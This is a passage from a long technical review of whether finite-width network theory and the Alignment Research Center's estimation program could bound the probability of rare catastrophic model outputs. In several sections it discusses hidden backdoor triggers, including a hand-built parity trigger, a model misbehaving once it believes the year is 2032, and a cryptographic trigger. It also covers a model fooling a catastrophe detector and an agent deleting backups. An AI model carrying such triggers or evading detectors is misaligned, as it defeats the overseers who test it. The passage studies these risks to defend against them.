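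In this case, more feature learning brings a finite network closer to its infinite-width limit, contrary to the commenter's worry. In a deeper network with four linear layers, however, stronger feature learning raised the peak variance of the training error, although the kernels' variance still fell relative to their squared mean.

The expansion gives the spread of outcomes over random initializations, which limits its use in a safety argument because a single network can lie anywhere within that spread. It also takes too much memory and computation for realistic training. In general, the calculation has to store and invert a matrix with about T⁴P⁴ entries, where T is the number of time steps and P is the number of training examples. With 100 of each, the matrix has 10¹⁶ entries. Bordelon and Pehlevan describe their derivation as having the rigor of physics rather than that of a formal proof.

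### Bayesian networks and diagrams

Instead of using gradient descent, Bayesian learning starts from an ensemble of random networks and keeps those whose outputs agree with the data. At infinite width, this selection leaves the distribution of the hidden features unchanged. Roberts and Yaida calculate how this distribution changes at finite width, to order 1/n.

We can see the effect with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and one training example. As before, the output is a Gaussian whose variance S depends on the hidden activations. Scale it so that S has mean 1 and variance 5/n. If we keep only networks whose output equals y, those with a large S are more likely to remain when y is large. To first order, the mean of S moves to

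1 + (5/2n)(y² − 1).

For y = 2 and width 256, S rises by 2.9%, so the hidden layer has adapted only slightly to the target. With several outputs, each target adds a term of the same form. If there are as many outputs as hidden neurons, these terms can add up to a change of order 1, and the first correction is no longer small.

This expansion still starts from a fixed kernel, so it has the same limitations as the trained-network formula. It also describes an idealized posterior distribution rather than the single network a developer trains by gradient descent.

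The diagram rules of Guillen and colleagues cover the NTK only at initialization. The rules' predictions closely match sampled kernels, which supports the starting point of the trained-network formula but doesn't test the formula's prediction after training.

### Large learning rates

The linear example also shows how the assumption that corrections are small fails. For a network of width 256 with a target of 0, an initial output of 1 and an initial kernel of 2, training with very small steps leaves the kernel at 1.996.

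With a learning rate of 1.25, ηH is 2.5. The fixed-kernel theory then predicts that the output is multiplied by −1.5 at every step, so after ten steps its magnitude is 58 and still growing. But under the exact equations, the output grows to a magnitude of about 5.3 in five steps, at which point the 1/n terms are large enough to shrink the kernel. After ten steps the output is close to 0 and the kernel has settled at about 1.0, half its initial value.

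A wider network takes more steps before its kernel falls, but training can converge only if the kernel falls below 2/η = 1.6. The kernel therefore changes by an amount of order 1 at every width, even though each term that causes the change carries a factor of 1/n.

Researchers call this behavior a catapult. In a related effect, the edge of stability, the kernel grows during training until it reaches 2/η and then oscillates around that value. Bordelon and Pehlevan reproduced this effect in networks of width 500 trained on one example. The average kernel followed the infinite-width mean-field equations through the oscillations, and the variance between networks could shrink. An expansion around a limit that learns features can therefore remain valid at large step sizes that break the expansion around a fixed kernel.

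### Long training

Roberts and Yaida start from a Taylor series around the initial weights and note that it needs more terms the further the weights move. In the linear example with small steps, the kernel is 2√(1 + f²/n), where f is the output and n is the width, so the first correction is accurate only while f² is much smaller than n. With squared error, the output stops at its target. Cross-entropy loss has no such stopping point, because a larger output for the right answer always lowers the loss. The output keeps growing, though only as the logarithm of the training time, and the correction eventually becomes large.

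The expansion becomes unreliable sooner along directions that the network learns slowly. The kernel's matrix usually has eigenvalues of very different sizes, and errors along a direction with eigenvalue λ take about 1/(ηλ) steps to disappear. The correction must therefore be small relative to λ, not just relative to the largest eigenvalue. If finite width shifts the matrix by 1% of its largest eigenvalue, it can double the speed of learning along a direction whose eigenvalue is 1% of the largest, or stop learning there altogether. The formula for the trained network contains the inverse of the same matrix, so its correction terms are largest along these directions.

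### Large data sets

A correction that is small for each pair of training examples can be large for the whole set. In the linear network above, with P orthogonal training inputs of equal length, every eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is 2 at infinite width. At width n, each entry of the matrix is off by only about 1/√n, but by a standard result on random matrices, the eigenvalues spread between 1 + (1 − √(P/n))² and 1 + (1 + √(P/n))² for P up to n. With 256 neurons, they lie roughly between 1.8 and 2.2 for 3 examples, and between 1 and 5 for 256 examples.

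Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same dependence during training. The variance part of the correction to the training error was of order P/n, where P is the number of training examples and n is the width, and the leading approximation broke down when P became comparable to n. When each example appears only once, the number of input components replaces P. Stronger feature learning reduced the variance in both cases but did not remove the dependence.

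Rigorous results have even stricter requirements. *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* cites proofs that gradient descent reaches zero training loss if the width is at least on the order of the number of training examples to the fourth power. For 1,000 examples, that is about a trillion neurons per layer. This width is sufficient but not necessary, since much narrower networks train without difficulty.

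Current language models are far from meeting any such condition. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens and represents each by 12,288 numbers, a ratio of more than 20 million to one. Tokens are not orthogonal inputs, and the patterns in text and images repeat, so the effective number of examples is smaller than the raw count. But nobody has a formula for that effective number that could be used in an error bound.

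The closest test on real data used a six-layer convolutional network and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained eight networks at each of several widths. Wider networks learned faster and reached a lower error. This held even after the predictions of the eight networks were averaged, so finite width changed the average behavior as well as adding scatter. The fitted learning speed changed in proportion to 1/n in the wider networks but departed from that relationship below a width of about 100. On a smaller subset of the images, the 1/n law described the speed well. The experiment supports the form of the first correction, but Bordelon and Pehlevan fitted its size to the trained networks rather than calculating it in advance.

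## Whether trained networks stay close enough to random ones

Cumulant propagation needs only a network's weights, so anyone can run it on a trained network. But it is accurate on random networks because their weights are independent, which keeps the higher cumulants small. The fifth premise, that everything still holds after training, therefore depends on how independent the trained weights remain.

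### What training adds to the weights

For one training example, a gradient step changes the weight from neuron j to neuron i in proportion to δᵢaⱼ, where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and δᵢ is the sensitivity of the loss to neuron i's preactivation. The change to the whole weight matrix is an outer product of two vectors, so it acts along a single direction. When many steps change the weights in similar directions, the weight matrix becomes a random matrix plus a few strong directions.

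These directions barely show in the individual weights. A random matrix of width 256 with weight variance 2/n has typical weights of magnitude about 0.088 and stretches no vector by more than a factor of about 2.8. Training could add an equally strong direction by changing each weight by about 0.011, and the addition would make up 1.5% of the sum of the squared weights.

The expansion assumes that small correlations between neurons combine with random signs and mostly cancel. Training can align the signs so that the correlations add up. Suppose each of 256 neurons has its own Gaussian noise with variance 1, plus 1/16 of a shared feature g that is on for one input in a thousand. Scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, g is about 31.6 when on and −0.03 when off. It accounts for 0.4% of each neuron's variance and gives each neuron an excess kurtosis of only 0.015, which is less than that of the output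 of a random one-hidden-layer network of the same width.

A neuron in the next layer has 256 incoming weights of magnitude 1/16. If their signs are random, the feature typically makes up about 0.4% of this neuron's variance too. If training has made all the signs positive, the 256 contributions add up to g, so the feature makes up half of the variance and the excess kurtosis is about 250.

This preactivation exceeds 20 whenever the switch is on, so the true probability of exceeding 20 is one in a thousand. A calculation that uses the correct means and covariances and assumes a Gaussian gets the right variance, 2, but puts this probability at about 10⁻⁴⁵. Including the third cumulant raises the estimate only to about 5 × 10⁻⁴², because a few corrections to a Gaussian cannot describe a switch.

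### A trigger that low-order cumulants miss

In that example, the third cumulant at least indicates a problem. An effect can also leave every low-order cumulant unchanged. Let a, b and c be the outputs of three independent neurons, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. In network A, a fourth neuron computes d = abc. In network B, it computes d = −abc. In both networks, a detector neuron with activation ReLU(a + b + c + d − 3) outputs 1 if all four values are +1, and 0 otherwise.

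In network A the detector fires on one input in eight, and in network B it never fires. But any three of the four values are independent in both networks, so all cumulants up to the third are identical. The networks first differ in the joint fourth cumulant of a, b, c and d, which is +1 in A and −1 in B. A calculation with K = 3 that keeps only the cumulants up to the third must therefore give the same answer for both networks.

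With 21 neurons instead of four, the detector in network A fires about once in a million inputs, and the two networks agree on every cumulant up to the twentieth. Raising K to 21 is infeasible because a layer of width 256 has about 4 × 10⁵⁰ cumulants of that order. A ReLU network can compute such a product (a parity) with a few dozen neurons, so someone could write this trigger into a network by hand. Ordinary training is unlikely to find it because gradient descent, like the estimator, gets almost no signal from low-order statistics when the target is a large parity. The example therefore shows the difficulty an estimator would face in a network someone has tampered with, but it is less informative about typical trained networks.

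The Alignment Research Center expects typical trained networks to fall somewhere in between. It writes that specific higher-order deviations can become much more important in a trained network and that its algorithm would have to be adapted to track them.

### Trained networks of different widths

A related question is whether a trained network of realistic size behaves like its infinite-width limit. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), Jaehoon Lee and colleagues compared finite image classifiers with the kernel methods that describe infinitely wide ones. The kernels outperformed finite fully connected networks but did worse than finite convolutional ones. Large learning rates and weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights), both routine in practice, made finite networks behave differently from infinite ones.

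The limit in those comparisons has fixed features. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Nikhil Vyas and colleagues studied networks scaled so that features keep changing at large width. On CIFAR-5m, a set of several million synthetic images, wide networks of different widths had the same loss curves throughout training, made consistent predictions on individual test images, and had consistent preactivation distributions.

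On harder tasks, such as ImageNet and language modeling, deviations grew during training. Part of the deviation was random variation between initializations, which had a variance proportional to 1/width and was removed by averaging the outputs of several networks. The rest was a bias, so an average over several narrow networks still did worse than one wide network.

These results are more encouraging for the training theory of the previous section than for cumulant propagation, because a distribution can be the same at every width without being Gaussian. If each of n neurons carries 1/√n of the switch g, and the next layer's weights are all +1/√n, the next layer's preactivations have an excess kurtosis of about 250 whether n is 256 or a million. Agreement on ordinary test images is also weak evidence about events with a probability of one in a million.

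### Outliers in language models

Activations in trained language models are much further from Gaussian than those in random networks. Parulekar and Liu describe them as heavy-tailed and dominated by outliers, and say this structure can remain after a transformation that removes all correlations. They see this structure as one reason quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) tends to overestimate the probability of rare outputs.

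*LLM.int8()* (Tim Dettmers and colleagues, 2022), a paper on storing models at lower numerical precision, reported that in transformers with 6.7 billion parameters or more, extreme values occur in nearly every layer and in the same few coordinates, which make up about 0.1% of the features. Setting these coordinates to zero worsened perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 600% to 1,000%, while removing the same number of random features worsened it by about 0.1%. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Mingjie Sun and colleagues, 2024) reported single activations up to 100,000 times larger than others. These activations stay nearly constant across inputs and occur at particular tokens, such as the first in a text.

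Whether such outliers ruin a cumulant calculation depends on how the calculation treats tokens. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 on most tokens but takes the value 1,000 on one token in 2,000. Its excess kurtosis over all tokens is about 2,000. If the large value always occurs at the first token, a calculation that handles each position separately can treat it as a large mean without difficulty. But in some models, massive activations also occur at the first period or line break, whose position changes from text to text. The calculation would need to account for where that punctuation falls.

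### Calculations on trained weights

The most favorable evidence comes from small classifiers. Fischer, René and colleagues also applied their method to networks trained on an artificial two-class task and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Means and covariances captured most of the processing in the internal layers, although the first layer also used higher-order correlations in the data. Wu and colleagues report that Fischer's group also trained small models on the calculated loss instead of on samples.

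They computed the statistics separately for each class of input. This matters for the switch problem, because a mixture of ten distributions, one per digit, can be far from Gaussian even if each of the ten is Gaussian. So the method works partly because the labels supply the most important structure in advance. There are no labels for a failure nobody has seen. Classification also depends on the bulk of each distribution rather than its tails.

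Wu and colleagues also tried training with cumulant propagation. They took a random "teacher" network of width 16 with four hidden layers and trained a "student" of width 8 and the same depth to imitate it. One version reduced the calculated loss between the two networks at each gradient step, and the other reduced the loss on sampled inputs, with a similar amount of arithmetic per step. Training on the calculated loss worked well but was slightly less efficient than training on samples. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because the student stops being random as it trains. But the networks are also very narrow, with depth-to-width ratios of 0.25 and 0.5, and the expansion would work poorly at those ratios even without training, so the experiment cannot separate the two possible causes.

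The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) considers a trained network simple enough to study theoretically. The network has n₀ inputs, one very wide hidden layer with random incoming weights, and output weights trained by gradient descent. The researchers do not expect cumulant propagation to work for this network, because training the output weights can make the final preactivation approximate almost any polynomial of the inputs, including one whose largest cumulants are of high order.

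The researchers instead describe the polynomial directly, by writing it in Hermite polynomials and collecting the coefficients of degree d in an array with n₀ᵈ entries. Every cumulant of the preactivation is then an infinite sum of products of these arrays. The estimator receives the arrays as extra input, which is feasible because the arrays up to the degree needed have fewer entries than a very wide hidden layer has output weights. The researchers believe an algorithm could learn the arrays alongside gradient descent.

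The hard part is adding up the infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force can do this with no more compute than sampling would use. For layers that are large but not enormous, the researchers reported substantial partial progress but no complete algorithm, and had not published the details. They warned that the finished method might be slower than sampling in practice.

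### AlgZoo

The center has also started from trained networks small enough that a complete explanation seems possible. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The family the center has studied longest is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Each of these networks is recurrent, meaning it reads one number at a time and updates its hidden ReLU neurons with the same weights at every step.

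For each network, the researchers try to calculate its accuracy on random Gaussian sequences from the weights alone:

| Hidden neurons | Sequence length | Parameters | Accuracy | Calculation from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Far cheaper than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

The 10-parameter network outputs a score for each of two positions. The difference between the scores is a piecewise linear function of the two inputs, with six pieces. In four pieces, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the difference is almost proportional to x₀ − x₁, but the two coefficients differ in size by about one part in 2,048. The network's decision boundary is therefore slightly tilted from the line x₀ = x₁, and the network gets the inputs between the two lines wrong. These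 make up 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs, or about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Estimating the error rate this accurately by sampling would take tens of thousands of inputs.

The number of pieces grows exponentially with depth, so checking every piece soon takes a lot of computation. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. *AlgZoo* somewhat hesitantly describes this network as more or less fully understood.

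In the network with 432 parameters, they looked for neurons with a recognizable purpose and found five that track the largest number so far, some of them leaving out a recent number. Leaving a number out is useful for this task because the maximum of the rest equals the second-largest number in the sequence exactly when the number left out is the largest. They used this principle to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons and an accuracy of 99%, better than the trained network.

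But they could not use this insight to estimate the trained network's accuracy. Most of the network's other 11 neurons are densely connected, and the descriptions of the five are only approximate, with errors that matter more as the neurons get more complex. Running the network on 10,000 random sequences gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. This takes roughly 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Hilton writes that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough. The center has posed this as an open challenge, to be judged on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, because a single estimate can be right by luck.

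AlgZoo shows that we can have every weight of a trained network, and a good idea of the method it uses, and still lack a competitive estimate. This isn't direct evidence that the 1/n expansion fails, because even the largest of the three networks, unrolled over ten numbers, resembles one with ten layers of 16 neurons, a depth-to-width ratio of about 0.6. It also reuses its weights, and the Alignment Research Center expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs. A cleaner test would run cumulant propagation on a wide MLP at successive points in training and compare its error with that of sampling.

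### Structure, randomness and advice

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured part, which training selected to lower the loss, and a random part, which the existing methods could handle. They take the idea from Terence Tao's "structure versus randomness" in number theory and leave its development to future work.

In the example with the rare switch, the split solves the problem completely. If the estimator has the information that all 256 neurons share a switch that is on for one input in a thousand, it can do one calculation with the switch on and another with it off. In each case the next preactivation is exactly Gaussian with variance 1, and weighting the two results by 0.001 and 0.999 gives the correct probability. A few extra numbers replace an infinite series of cumulants. The parity trigger has an equally short description, d = abc. Such descriptions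 are hard to find in a network that nobody designed.

The center calls this extra information "advice." In its May 2026 post, it compares the program to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. In the inductive step, an algorithm would update the advice after every gradient step so that it always points to the deviations that matter. The advice might take the form of a new, more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. The center says this probably doesn't work as stated. A network might begin by computing a one-way function of its own weights, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The estimator may then need a short description of the function's output, which a description of the weights would not provide.

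*Competing with sampling* states the goal more exactly, as a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every architecture has an estimator at least as accurate as sampling with the same compute, provided that the estimator is given advice no longer than the weights, up to a constant factor. The estimator has to answer a question chosen at random from a large family, because otherwise the advice could contain the answer. In the version meant for practice, a second algorithm monitors training and writes the advice in about the time that training takes, which would roughly double the compute needed for training.

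Two features of this version limit what it could guarantee. Its accuracy is averaged over the random choices made in training, so the estimate could still be inaccurate for a particular network, as with the theorems for random MLPs. The estimator also does not check the advice. The Alignment Research Center considers this acceptable because the algorithm that produces the advice has access to the whole training run, but anyone relying on the estimate would have to trust that algorithm too.

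Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) argues for watching a network during training because the finished weights, although they determine everything the network does, could be too hard to analyze. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its input-output behavior. No feasible analysis could find the structure in weights scrambled this way, but an observer of training could record each piece of structure as it formed. This argument concerns the worst case, and ordinary training is not designed to scramble anything.

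The same post gives the game-playing network AlphaZero as an example of what advice might look like. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights, so a very short program describes it completely. But that program takes as long to run as the original training, so useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. The author calls these thoughts half-baked and says that the center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. The post says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

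In the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one participant doubts that the missing piece is within reach, arguing that explaining anything interesting requires solving capacity allocation, the problem of how an explanation should use its limited room, and that nobody knows how to do this. A reply says that the plan has become more concrete over the past year and no longer seems to need such a solution. Only structured quantities need an explanation, and for a quantity chosen at random it can be empty, as with random networks.

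The program has theorems and code for random MLPs, but for training it has only a plan and a few partial results. As of late September 2026, the Alignment Research Center had published nothing on its blog since the June post. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the center in 2026, writes that he thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, including the behavior of a large language model. He puts the chance that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the network at "less than 50-50", and the chance that the center reaches its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

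## What a safety argument would need from such estimates

The argument needs its sixth premise because even an exact calculation from a trained network's weights can leave open whether the network is safe. For example, an AI agent that manages a company's servers might choose one action from a list for each request, and it must never choose the one that deletes the backups. Wu and Hilton state the general problem as estimating the probability that a model M produces a target output t on a random input from a distribution D. Here t is the action that deletes the backups. If the estimate is one in a billion, whether the agent is safe still depends on where D came from, whether t covers every way of destroying the backups, how the developer arrived at this particular network, and what requests the agent will receive later.

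### A distribution for the inputs

The calculations for random networks used Gaussian inputs, and the tests on language models used independent tokens. Simple formulas describe both of these distributions, but no simple formula describes the requests from a company's staff, and the developer has only a record of past requests.

The developer could train a second network to turn Gaussian noise into realistic requests. This would define D exactly, and an estimator could treat the two networks as one longer network. But the second network was also trained on data. A participant in the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that this approach "just passes the buck", because the estimator now has to explain that network as well.

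Errors in D matter most for rare combinations. Suppose the agent deletes the backups only if a request has three features, each of which occurs in one request in 1,000. If the features are independent, the failure rate is one in a billion. If a server outage tends to produce all three at once, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. The agent's weights may contain nothing about outages, so no analysis of the weights alone would reveal the correlation.

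### A definition of the dangerous outcome

Checking whether the agent chose the deletion from its list is easy, but an agent that can write scripts could also overwrite the backups, or destroy them in several steps that each look harmless, and that check would miss both. The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes a catastrophe detector C, where C(y) is 1 if the output y is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector could be a team of language models with plenty of time to investigate. The quantity to estimate is then the average of C(M(x)), so the estimator has to analyze the detector as well as M.

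This makes the calculation much larger. An audience member at Hilton's talk said that realistic failures would involve long interactions. Hilton agreed that the method would have to follow a model through many steps of generated text and calls to outside programs, and that this sounds "scarily ambitious".

The detector's mistakes also limit what the estimate can show. If C wrongly flags one harmless output in a million, its average is about one in a million even when the agent destroys the backups only once in a billion requests. A developer who trained against that number would mostly remove false alarms. A model smarter than the detector might also fool it, which the center treats as a separate problem.

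### Networks that training has selected

The error limit has to hold for the network that the developer releases. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 versions of the agent, each of which deletes the backups once in a million requests. The estimator is accurate for 990 versions but gives a rate a thousand times too low for the other 10. A version picked at random has only a 1% chance of a bad estimate, but if the developer releases the version with the lowest estimate, it will be one of those 10.

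Training against the estimate applies the same selection at every gradient step. Wu and colleagues' theorems bound the average error over random weights, so they don't bound the error for the weights that training selects.

### A change in the inputs

If the requests change after release, but no request becomes more than r times as likely as it was under D, the new failure rate is at most r times the old one. For long inputs, r can be enormous. If the probability of each token rises by at most 10%, a request of 200 tokens can become 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, times as likely. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from one in a billion to 19%.

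Hilton's main reason for caring about tiny probabilities is such shifts. His example is a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. On ordinary present-day inputs, its failure rate is practically zero, and a correct estimate of that rate would be too. To find the problem by testing, someone would have to write documents that convince the model it is 2032, and a capable model might notice inconsistencies in them.

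With a good estimator, a tester would only need to find a distribution on which the trigger has an appreciable probability. For example, the tester could randomize the president's name and other details without knowing which combination looks convincing. The estimator might find three neurons that each detect one detail, then calculate how often all three would fire together.

Some triggers are too rare even for this. If the trigger is the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number, any distribution written by someone who doesn't know the factors gives them a probability of around 10⁻³⁰⁰. Training the agent to reduce a probability that small would have no effect. Hilton suggests that a tester who can't produce a triggering input could sometimes still define the distribution indirectly, for example as all inputs that a cryptographic hash function maps to a long string of zeros. But the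 tester would first have to suspect a trigger of that kind.

### Effective theory and interpretability

A more modest case for the 1/n expansion does not require it to produce failure probabilities. The LessWrong post *Deep neural networks are not opaque* responds to AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the matrices inside neural networks are opaque. The post compares a list of weights to a list of the positions and velocities of all molecules in a gas. Temperature, pressure and volume describe a gas well, though nobody understands it by reading such a list. Roberts and Yaida's theory supplies similar quantities for networks, including the NTK, and predicts how they change with depth, width and training.

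A commenter replied that this is a different kind of opacity from the one Yudkowsky meant. Suppose GPT-3 states that Geneva is the capital of Switzerland. Someone concerned with safety wants to know from the weights whether the model believes this or is pretending not to know the right answer, and the commenter did not see how an effective theory would help. The post's author accepted that this might be right, but argued that detecting lies first requires a theory with the right concepts. The post also does not explain how a network's behavior changes with its inputs, and the author expects that research on this would probably advance capabilities more than alignment.

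I find no answer in the theory to the commenter's example.

 

Roberts and Yaida's formula for a trained network amounts to regression on features that adapt to the data, so someone could examine those features. But there are about as many of them as the network has weights, and they would still have to work out which features matter for deleting backups.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that several lines of research, including the study of infinite width and depth, are growing into a "learning mechanics". This would relate to interpretability as physics relates to biology, with each supporting the other. On safety, the paper argues that governments will probably need to regulate AI, and that it is hard to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe. A theory could identify the relevant variables and put interpretability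 on firmer foundations.

They also write that this research favors accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds and mainly describes coarse statistics. They expect the theory to break down for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks. An agent with a rare trigger could well be such a network, so the theory would probably contribute indirectly to a safety argument, through better interpretability tools.

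### Estimating catastrophe and training against it

The Alignment Research Center wants to use the estimates directly in training. In its proposed scheme, one optimizer searches for input distributions D on which the average of C(M(x)) is high, while training changes M to make that average low. This is adversarial training, except that the adversary looks for distributions instead of single inputs. Sampling would be far too slow for rare catastrophes, so the scheme needs an estimator for the average.

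The center illustrates the possible gain with a detector that fires only if three conditions all hold. If each has a probability of one in a million and they are independent, the detector fires with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Observing it fire would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million, though the result would be very rough because each condition would occur only about once. Showing that the conditions are independent requires analyzing the model and the inputs. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

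The center's June 2026 post lists four requirements for the full plan: estimators for many kinds of computation, tools that turn the structure added during training into advice, a way to handle real-world inputs, and a mathematically defined score for good behavior. An optional fifth is a way to check whether an output looks good for the right reasons. The algorithm for random MLPs is an example of the estimators the plan needs.

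### The matching sampling principle

The plan depends on a conjecture about which estimators exist. It concerns an architecture M whose parameters θ define a function M_θ(c, x), where c (the context) and x are random strings of bits and the output is a real number. According to the Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle, every architecture has an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant times as long as θ, with the following properties for every ε > 0:

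1. G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in at most a constant times Time(M_θ)/ε², where Time(M_θ) is the time needed to run M_θ on one input.
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
3. G is mechanistic.

Running M_θ on 1/ε² random inputs takes the time stated in the first condition and has the error stated in the second. The third condition has no formal definition. Roughly, G must deduce its answer from the structure of the computation, without relying on untested inputs being similar to tested ones.

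Suppose a simple calculation from the weights gives an average of 0 for a function of n bits, and G then evaluates the function on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but without a further explanation, a mechanistic estimator has to return 100/2ⁿ, because it has accounted for only those 100 inputs.

For the agent, c could be the company's settings and x the request, with an output of 1 for a deletion. If deletions have probability p, the variance is about p, so the second condition allows a squared error of ε²p. An error of p/10 then requires 1/ε² = 100/p, which is 10¹¹ runs of the network when p is one in a billion. The principle alone would therefore not reduce the computation needed to estimate rare events. The center expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better on highly structured ones, such as trained networks,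 but the conjecture does not include this.

The main reason to believe the principle is that a deviation too large to be chance should have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple calculation predicts 50%. A sampler can detect the difference with about 10,000 inputs. If the difference arises because different parts of the circuit reuse the same bits, π can describe the reuse and G can correct its calculation. Alternatively, the output might depend on only 10 of the bits and happen to be 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then π only has to list those bits, and G can try every combination.

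The second case also shows why the center's general goal is only to match sampling. With time for 512 runs, G could check half of the combinations but would have to guess the rest, so its error would be only somewhat smaller than a sampler's.

Solved cases also provide evidence for the principle. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes estimators for several random problems, such as estimating the probability that every output neuron of a random one-layer ReLU network is active, or the number of solutions to a random logical formula. The estimators multiply in one condition at a time and simplify the result after each step. None of these problems has learned parameters, so none needs an explanation π. They support the principle where there is no structure to explain, unlike in a trained agent.

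The version meant for practice uses an explaining algorithm that monitors training. It allows any training algorithm, so in principle it could cover networks selected for a low estimate. But it fixes the training algorithm before choosing the explaining algorithm, and training against the estimate makes each depend on the other. The center also considered a version in which the estimator could check π, but compensating for the selection of θ would multiply the running time by the length of θ, which is infeasible for a large model.

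### The counterexample of December 2026

*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports on a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always strictly outperforms sampling. The paper measures this by the cumulative squared error, which adds up the squared errors as computation grows. A sampler's squared error after N samples is proportional to 1/N, so its total grows without limit, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. For the total to be finite, the squared error must fall slightly faster than 1/N, which corresponds to a logarithmic speedup.

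They found estimators that achieve this for the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula and for products of random tensors summed over shared indices. They also achieved it for the covariance of the output of a series of linear operations, even in the worst case. But during a collaboration between the two organizations, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The researchers verified the counterexample in the proof checker Lean.

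The counterexample strictly disproves a version of the conjecture that counts queries to random functions. Extending it to ordinary computation may require assuming that certain problems are hard, but Hilton and colleagues consider the main conjecture very likely false.

The matching sampling principle requires an estimator to do as well as sampling, up to a constant factor in running time. The counterexample rules out only a guaranteed improvement beyond that, so it does not refute the principle. Hilton and colleagues call the counterexample a small negative update on the principle and on the center's program.

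Strict outperformance is not always possible, which removes a possible shortcut. If it were, researchers could have replaced the undefined word "mechanistic" with a purely formal target and had AI systems search for estimators that met it. That target would still have been imperfect, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods often outperform random sampling in the same way without being mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues now consider the work on the conjecture, which took about a person-year, a strategic mistake, partly because it was predictable that AI systems would soon be able to solve such formal problems.

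### The no-coincidence conjecture

The belief that explanations exist comes from an older idea of the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, we would expect someone to find out why.

The center's Eric Neyman presents a precise version in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits C, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits without sending two inputs to the same output. C has the property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and a random permutation sends each of them to an output ending in n zeros with probability about 2⁻ⁿ. A random permutation therefore has property P with probability about exp(−2ⁿ), or about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10.

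Under the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that takes a circuit C and an advice string π. V accepts every C with property P when given some π of polynomial length, but it rejects 99% of random circuits whatever π it is given. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weaker form implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

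The claim that an agent never deletes the backups, whatever the request, has the same form as P, but V's acceptance would not prove it. A circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n has property P with probability about 37%. V has to accept every circuit that has P, and in these circuits the untouched bits may be the only visible reason that P holds. If so, V would also accept the other 63% of such circuits, which have the same untouched bits but don't have P.

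Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose random neural networks in place of circuits. Using Roberts and Yaida's expansion to first order, they show that a deep random network's outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero over a standard Gaussian. The hyperbolic tangent and a ReLU shifted down by 1/√(2π) meet this condition, but the ordinary ReLU does not.

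Their conjecture uses hyperbolic-tangent networks with n inputs, n outputs and a depth of order log n. It concerns the property that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of +1s and −1s gives an output that is negative in every component. This property is meant to be rare, but as stated it is not. Each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so if the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have the property, while the conjecture allows explanations for only 1%. Considering only half of the output components would fix this, because the probability of the property would then be about exp(−2^(n/2)).

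A harder problem is that the expansion describes a fixed set of inputs, but the property involves 2ⁿ inputs at once. Dunbar and Aaronson note that networks may need to be exponentially wide for the dependence between their outputs to be exponentially small, as it is for random circuits. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

### Objections and replies

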